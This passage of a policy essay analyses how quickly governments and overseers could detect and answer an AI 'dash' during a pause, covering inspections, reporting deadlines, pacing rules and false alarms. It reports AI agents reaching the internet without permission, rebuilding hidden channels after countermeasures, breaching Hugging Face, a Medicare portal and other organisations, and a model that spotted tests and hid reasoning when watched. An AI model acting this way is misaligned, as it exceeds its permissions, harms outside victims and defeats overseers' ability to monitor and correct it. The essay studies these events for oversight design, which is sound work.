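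The starting date matters here as well. OpenAI's agents first gained indirect internet access on 26 May, without permission, 55 days before OpenAI made the connection. The company had an earlier chance on 4 July, when the agents' activity caused an outage. It revoked the credentials they had used, deleted their messages to one another and fixed the flaw they had exploited. Four days later they had found another way to communicate, and three days after that they were inside Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore had a week's partial warning, but its response time didn't end on 4 July because its countermeasures didn't work.

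METR and Redwood Research, both independent research groups, did not publish their outside review until 26 August. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, which excluded the first unauthorised internet access and the July outage.

The other two cases took longer. On 10 September OpenAI told the American government that on 18 June its agents had accessed a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older people. Those 84 days include both the time the company took to notice the access and the time it then took to report it. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during wrongly configured tests, the earliest of them in April. In both cases, an overseer can't tell from the total delay alone whether the company needed better monitoring or a stricter duty to report.

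Whether detection takes 9 days or 84 would matter a great deal in a dash. If a dash takes six months and the rival needs three months to respond, the rival has about 91 days to detect it. A 9-day delay would leave 82 days to spare, while an 84-day delay would leave a week.

These incidents are only a proxy for detecting a rival's dash, and it is hard to say in which direction they mislead. OpenAI had access to its own systems and records, which a foreign government would lack, and this suggests a dash would take longer to detect. But a dash could also be easier to detect, because it lasts months while the attack lasted days, may require construction and large amounts of power, and is something intelligence services are actively looking for. The incidents also came from agents pursuing the goals of a test, with no company trying to conceal a programme. They are much better evidence of how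 companies monitor their own systems and report what they find.

The delays in the table are probably shorter than usual, because it includes only incidents that a victim noticed or a developer disclosed. An April incident that takes a year to come to light cannot appear in a record compiled in 2026. Hugging Face had also published its own account before OpenAI knew of its part in the attack, so OpenAI's nine-day delay may have been shorter because a victim was already investigating, which would not happen if a developer's agents left no obvious damage.

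### Internal use as a blind spot

Release dates don't show what a developer does with a model before release. When OpenAI announced its finding about Astra on 7 August, it also paused internal activities with the model that didn't meet its new security requirements, so work with Astra was already under way. If the danger lies in what the developer itself can do with the model, the public's warning time falls from 27 days to zero or less.

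Some models never reach customers. One model involved in the Hugging Face attack was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI (2026) later described it as an internal research prototype that it had never intended to release. OpenAI told the public about the prototype while explaining the attack. GPT-6.1 Astra was publicly known, but a ranking of released models would have omitted it for the 50 days between OpenAI's announcement that it was holding the model back and the release of GPT-6.2 Astra.

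The same gap may affect findings about AI research. OpenAI described GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model it had deployed *externally* at the High level for self-improvement, so an internal model may have reached that level earlier. Whether one did could be the most important fact about the model for a rival trying to estimate OpenAI's pace.

By Anthropic's own index, Claude "led" under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, with people still supervising the work. When Anthropic published these figures on 17 September, the August figure was only weeks old, but outsiders seeing the index for the first time learned of six months of change at once. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact percentages deserve some doubt. The increase would still be large if the true August figure were half as high.

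Leading more of the work doesn't necessarily speed it up, but most of METR's team judged that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. Suppose a dash needs 12 months of work at the old pace, and from the first day the developer uses an unreleased model that doubles its speed. After three months it has done six months' work and will finish in three more months. A rival that knows when the dash began, but doesn't know about the model, expects it to last another nine months. If the rival needs three months to respond, it thinks it can wait six months, but it has to start that day.

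Published discoveries sometimes reveal an internal model before its release. In September OpenAI claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, using a model it had not released. On 6 October it published 722 mathematical manuscripts by the same model, which was still unreleased. The mathematician Levent Alpöge later presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, made with help from a research version of Claude. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), communities working on proof-checking software said they had verified the proof.

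Outsiders can detect AI progress in mathematics unusually easily, because a company gains prestige by publishing a proof and other people can check it without access to the model. But a better way to train AI is worth more if competitors don't know about it. A lack of striking publications is therefore poor evidence that a developer has no striking model, particularly if it would use such a model mainly for AI research.

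Exame also cites Axios interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Employees said that both companies' next models outperform every released system in mathematics, science and AI research, that they have become harder to control in internal tests, and that some may never be released. One option under discussion was to keep future frontier models inside the laboratories. This could be the cautious choice if the alternative is to sell a model that does not stay within its limits. But the interval between finding a capability and releasing it would then never end, while the developer's own research could keep accelerating. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system inside the company does not remove the risks.

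OpenAI says it now requires an alignment evaluation before internal use of Astra and similar models. It would help if the company reported the day a model passes, because that date comes before release. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that the four outside groups that signed agreements with OpenAI on 16 November will begin with models in training and internal use.

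## Using the measures in oversight decisions

Outside evaluators who can see internal models still need someone to act on what they find. The margin depends on three times, all of which overseers can influence. A limit on models or chips lengthens B, frequent inspections shorten D, and a countermeasure prepared in advance shortens R. Most rules that would make these changes are still proposals. In November 2026 Nautilus reported that the American and Chinese governments had so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

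### A limit defined by breakout time

The September 2026 proposal for an enforceable pause takes its central idea from the Iran agreement. Governments would estimate how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted model to a gravely dangerous one, and set the limit so that this would take at least two to three years.

The author's main argument is that AI speeds up its own development, so a capability limit set just below the danger level leaves the least warning. A fixed limit on chips also falls short, because it allows a project the same number of chips whatever model it starts with. A minimum breakout time lets governments allow more chips if the starting model is weaker. The author suggests that a pause allowing GPT-6 and a given number of chips might have the same breakout time as one allowing the weaker Fable 5.0 and twice as many chips.

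The target is long because the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of three. If officials aim for three years and the actual time is one year, a rival that needs four months to detect a dash and three to respond still has five months to spare. If they aim for one year and the actual time is four months, the rival's response comes three months too late. The author concedes that a one-year minimum is arbitrary, but defends it because many organisations hold their top-level meetings only once a year.

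The limit would also change. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, the authority overseeing the pause could order the deletion of the best permitted model. If someone released an open-weight model above the limit, nobody could recall it, so the authority would instead reduce the number of chips each party may hold.

### Whether anyone could measure it

The proposal sets a three-year target for breakout time but gives no procedure for measuring it. Its author judges that, at the current pace, developers are one to two years from AI that can improve itself without human help. If that estimate is right, breakout time is already below the target, and governments would have to delete models, restrict chips or do both to reach it.

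Deleting models alone would not be enough. The author estimates that open-weight models are 6 to 8 months behind the best closed ones, and a cheat could start from an open model. Deleting every better model would therefore lengthen breakout time from 12–24 months to 18–32 months at most, and by less if the cheat remembered how the deleted models worked.

The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in compute makes research six times slower, which gives a rough idea of where to set the chip limit. If breakout would take 12 months with today's compute, stretching it to 36 means holding each party to about a quarter of that compute, or between 13% and 30% across the project's range for the slowdown. If breakout would take 24 months with today's compute, the limit rises to about 60%. In this example, two experts who differ by only a year about present breakout time would disagree by more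 than a factor of two about how many chips to allow.

An authority could get a better estimate than guesswork by timing a team that rebuilds a permitted model from an older one, using only the chips a cheating developer might have. This would measure the speed of research without creating anything forbidden. It would be less informative about the final stage before a dangerous capability, which no one has yet completed.

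*AI Pause Regs Look Risky*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, raises a broader objection to any fixed level of permitted capability. It estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer the same set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost $1 million in three years. Many more countries and companies could then afford powerful AI, so regulators would have to monitor more and more of them, and eventually ordinary chips and software too. The essay also argues that a pause is unlikely to be temporary, because researchers do not seem close to controlling powerful AI reliably.

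The tenfold figure measures the cost of using AI, not of developing it, and a pause would ban most of the research that makes AI cheaper. The number of possible cheats should therefore grow more slowly than the essay implies. That number is small for now. The researchers writing in Mint estimate that training a model significantly beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Their owner would also have to persuade the world that the chips were being used for something else, such as serving customers. The objection is still correct that governments cannot leave a limit on chips where they first set it. If training became three times as efficient each year, they would have to cut the limit to a third of its previous level every year just to keep breakout time from shrinking.

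### Inspections that become more frequent

Cutting the limit is politically hard, so governments may instead let breakout time shrink and try to detect violations sooner. The IAEA already sets shorter detection goals for material that takes less time to turn into a bomb. Gan suggests a standard for AI that, unlike the IAEA's goals, depends on the date.

The table applies that idea to the catch-up times in Gan's model, with 2 months to respond. The assumed detection rate is 80% per inspection, so two inspections would find a violation 96% of the time if their misses were unrelated. Cheating could start the day after a visit, so the interval between visits can't exceed half the response window if two are to fit within it.

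| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Latest useful detection (months after a dash begins) | Longest interval between inspections (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 8.3 | 4.1 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

Inspectors would have to visit more than twice as often by the end of the second year, even though neither country's best model had changed. A treaty could specify the formula instead of inspection dates, so that inspections would automatically become more frequent if a party installed chips faster than expected.

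Once inspectors can't work any faster, Gan's model offers a second safeguard, the scheduled end of the pause. A leader that restarts on a known date is exposed only until that date, even if it never detects the dash. Suppose detection and response take at least 8 months in total. In the model, catch-up time falls to 8 months soon after month 14. A pause that ended by about month 22 would have less than 8 months left when catch-up time reached 8 months, so a cheater would not have time to overtake the leader. A 36-month pause would leave the leader exposed from month 14 to about month 32.

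By the same calculation, governments would have to hold the review before month 14, while they still had time to agree on better inspections, fewer chips or an earlier end. A review on the second anniversary would come ten months too late.

### Rules that depend on a lead

AI companies have tied their own safety commitments to a different measure, their competitors' progress. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, used to commit the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI changed its own framework in a similar direction in 2025, and may now relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without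 them (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*).

Rules based on a company's lead and rules based on the margin can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose two companies are level, each is 4 months from a dangerous capability, and their government needs 5 months to detect a dash and respond. The margin is −1 month, so a margin-based rule would require both companies to stop, while a rule that applies only when a company has a significant lead would not require either to. If instead one company were 9 months ahead and the dangerous capability were two years away, the margin would be 19 months, and only the lead-based rule would require that company to stop if its safeguards fell short.

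Lead-based rules are weakest in a close race, which is when companies have the most reason to cut corners. The top position on Epoch AI's index changed hands four times in seven months, so few companies could have claimed a significant lead for long during that period.

The companies have a reason for these rules, since a developer that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Amodei as calling a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But that is an argument for getting rivals to stop together, and *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes one way to do it. When a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain research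 and the other developers do the same while they investigate. This does not require anyone to estimate a breakout time or prove a lead. According to the paper, competitors who agree to stop work together may violate antitrust law, so a government would probably have to authorise the arrangement.

Tests have to come early enough, because a model that fails one has already acquired the capability, and its developer may already be using it. A trigger tied to breakout time would stop work before the model acquires the capability, but it would rely on a much less certain estimate.

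### A wait before each new model builds the next

Companies can also slow down by delaying the use of a finished model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, sets out principles for legislation and describes what the company had done voluntarily. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Anthropic will start with 14 days and may lengthen the wait.

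Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that AI would need six more generations of Claude to reach the level he fears once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days. Even that overstates the delay, because researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait. If the new model would make them *s* times faster, a wait of *N* days delays their work by

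*N* × (1 − 1/*s*) days

| Wait for each model (days) | Delay over six models, if each doubles research speed (days) | Delay if each makes research ten times faster (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 42 | 76 |
| 60 | 180 | 324 |
| 90 | 270 | 486 |

The wait has the most effect when a new model speeds up research the most, which is when an overseer most needs the time. But a delay of 42 days spread over six generations would lengthen breakout time by only those 42 days. A 90-day wait would lengthen it by about nine months and be far more useful to an overseer.

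Fourteen days may be more useful as testing time. OpenAI took 9 days to connect the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, so a two-week wait could be long enough to catch a serious incident. It would probably be too short for outside testing like Astra's, for which evaluators had up to four weeks. The wait also doesn't prevent other uses of a new model inside the company, including misuse unrelated to AI research.

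Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. The Straits Times reports that the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if still dissatisfied in January. The six-week delay is longer than either of Google's two leads on Epoch AI's index, so Anthropic could lose its position. The decision shows that a company can slow down without a formal rule, but a government can't plan around a delay that lasts until the company is satisfied.

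### What current reporting rules provide

A government can respond to a dash only after it learns of it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required reports of critical safety incidents since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will add a shorter deadline from 1 January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice gives specific deadlines. All these deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so the last column adds the 9 days OpenAI took to recognise the attack by its own agents.

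| Rule | Deadline | Days from incident to report, if recognition takes 9 days |
|---|---|---|
| California, imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 10 |
| EU code, serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 11 |
| New York | 72 hours | 12 |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 14 |
| EU code, death | 10 days | 19 |
| California, other critical incidents | 15 days | 24 |
| EU code, other serious harm | 15 days | 24 |

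With the six-month dash and three-month response considered earlier, any of these reports would arrive well within the response window. If AI halved the dash to three months, the window would shrink to zero, and even a report on the first day would leave no time to spare. Shortening the reporting deadline from 15 days to 3 would gain 12 days, less than OpenAI could have gained by noticing its agents when they first reached the internet.

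The larger problem is that these rules mainly cover harm and security failures. A company that trains a far more capable model and uses it privately to speed up research may have no incident to report. California partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A dash that began just after one summary could run for three months before the next. Amodei's proposals would give earlier notice. According to Common Dreams, they include mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and government authority to block unsafe models.

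thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei presents his principles as a minimum and opposes a broad federal override of state laws. That matters for warning time, because a weak national law that replaced the state rules could lengthen the deadlines in the table.

*Embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside a company, could notice a dash that no reporting rule covers. Amodei wants them to have "employee-like access". In its assessment of Anthropic, for instance, METR told the public about models that the company had not yet released. But evaluators shorten the government's detection delay only if the company lets them see everything and they can tell the government what they see without the company's consent. They could miss a secret project at another site, or one that the government itself was running.

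The newest arrangement between governments is an incident channel. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States had announced one with China, along with a continuing dialogue on AI, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. Such a channel suits accidents. If an AI agent escaped from one country and attacked computers in the other, the first government could quickly explain that it had not ordered the attack. A government making a secret dash would have no reason to report it, so the channel can shorten R but will have little effect on D.

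### When the alarm is wrong

Even a good detection system will produce many false alarms if dashes are rare. Suppose the chance of a dash in any year is 2%, and inspectors raise an alarm 80% of the time when a dash is under way and 5% of the time when there is none. The table shows the results for 1,000 such years, then the effect of adding further checks with the same error rates.

| | Years with a dash | Years without one | Chance that the alarm is right |
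|---|---|---|---|
| All years | 20 | 980 | |
| One check raises an alarm | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| A second check agrees | 12.8 | 2.5 | 84% |
| A third check agrees | 10.2 | 0.1 | 99% |

Three out of four first alarms are false. If every alarm automatically ended a pause, a ten-year pause would have a 40% chance of collapsing because of a false alarm, even if everyone complied. Requiring a second check to confirm each alarm lowers that chance to about 2.5%. But the two checks together would detect only 64% of dashes, compared with 80% for the first alone.

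The improvement depends on the checks failing for different reasons. If half the false alarms came from an error common to both checks, such as a mistaken satellite analysis, two alarms together would be right only a third of the time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to verify compliance: security features built into chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. An alarm from a power sensor is much more convincing if a whistleblower supports it than if a second power sensor does.

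Governments could use the last three methods with little preparation, but all of them depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the chip features and monitoring devices until engineers make substantial progress. In an October 2026 interview with Shapira, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Gladstone AI co-founder Jeremie Harris predicts that a deadly AI accident will bring the two presidents to an agreement. But he says the technology to verify confidently that China had stopped does not exist. For now, governments would have to rely mostly on spies and people who know the secret to confirm that a country had stopped.

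How a government should respond to one alarm depends on how harmful a mistake would be. In the earlier example of the frightened government, waiting was worth 50 − 35*p*, attacking was worth 40 and covert sabotage was worth 48. Suppose that an ignored dash always succeeds, so that *p* is the chance that the alarm is right. After one alarm, waiting is worth about 41.4, which is better than attacking but worse than sabotage. If a second check then finds nothing, the chance of a dash falls to 6.4%, but sabotage is still slightly better than waiting. A government that sees little harm in sabotage would therefore sabotage a project even after inspectors had failed to confirm the alarm.

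Governments have a strong reason to agree on graded responses before any alarm occurs. After a first alarm, a government can ask for an explanation, send inspectors and prepare its countermeasure without using it. These steps do little harm if the alarm is false, and preparation shortens R if it is real. The government can wait for confirmation from an independent source before restarting its own research. Baker and colleagues also suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement, which protects the accused but takes time. They add that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a violation, so that a cheat could not delay confirmation indefinitely.

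An alarm has to be confirmed early enough to leave time for the response. Suppose a dash takes 9 months, the response takes 3 and the first alarm comes in month 4. The response must then begin by month 6, which leaves 2 months for confirmation. If each check takes a month, there is time for two more checks, but only if the parties have already agreed who will carry them out. Late in a long pause, there may be time for only one.

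The government also has to decide when to tell other countries. Asking the accused country for an explanation can quickly clear up a mistake, but it also gives a country that is cheating time to move chips and delete records. The request should arrive no earlier than the inspectors. The government can tell allies about the first alarm sooner, as long as the message includes the 25% figure as well as the evidence, because an ally that hears only "we have detected a dash" may start its own dash.

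### How the estimate can mislead

A single figure for breakout time leaves out most of what an analyst knows, so it is better to publish a range with its assumptions. The estimates for a hidden project, for example, ranged from 3 to 64 years. Which part of the range to use depends on the decision. When officials set a limit or an inspection schedule, they should plan for the short end, because too much caution would only slow progress or add a few visits. When they consider an attack, relying on the short end would mean risking war over a case that may be very unlikely. They would need the probability of each outcome and separate evidence that a dash had begun.

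Developers can also game whatever overseers count. If the limit applies to the chips held by one company, the owner can divide the chips among several companies. If it applies to a single training run, a developer can stop just below it and then improve the model in smaller steps. Baker and colleagues limit their methods to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so overseers would need another way to check work below that scale.

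Capability tests are vulnerable too. Rodriguez reports that, about half the time, Astra recognised that researchers were testing it, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. An overseer that relied on such a model's test results could overestimate breakout time even if nobody at the company lied. Cheating is harder when overseers count chips, measure power, test models and talk to staff, because a developer would have to falsify several unrelated indicators consistently.

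A movable limit could give a follower a reason to leak more efficient training methods. Under the September proposal, publishing such a method could force the leader to delete its best permitted model, while a follower that had only the next-best model would lose nothing. The authority could weaken this incentive by cutting the follower's chips whenever it could trace the leak, and by avoiding any automatic rule for which models to delete.

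Publishing estimates can encourage a race, so governments may prefer to exchange current figures in confidence. A panel with members from several countries, including the one being assessed, could check the figures for distortion before anyone used them to justify a decision. If its members disagreed, publishing a note of their disagreement would be more useful than publishing a compromise number.

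The most dangerous misuse is to treat a short breakout time as proof of hostile intent. A developer with many chips and a good model has a short breakout time even if it does not plan a dash, and Iran shortened its breakout time partly to gain leverage in negotiations. An agreement can guard against this misuse by stating that breakout time determines limits and inspection schedules, but that a short breakout time is never a violation in itself. A government that wanted to use force would then have to show that a dash was under way and that force could still stop it.
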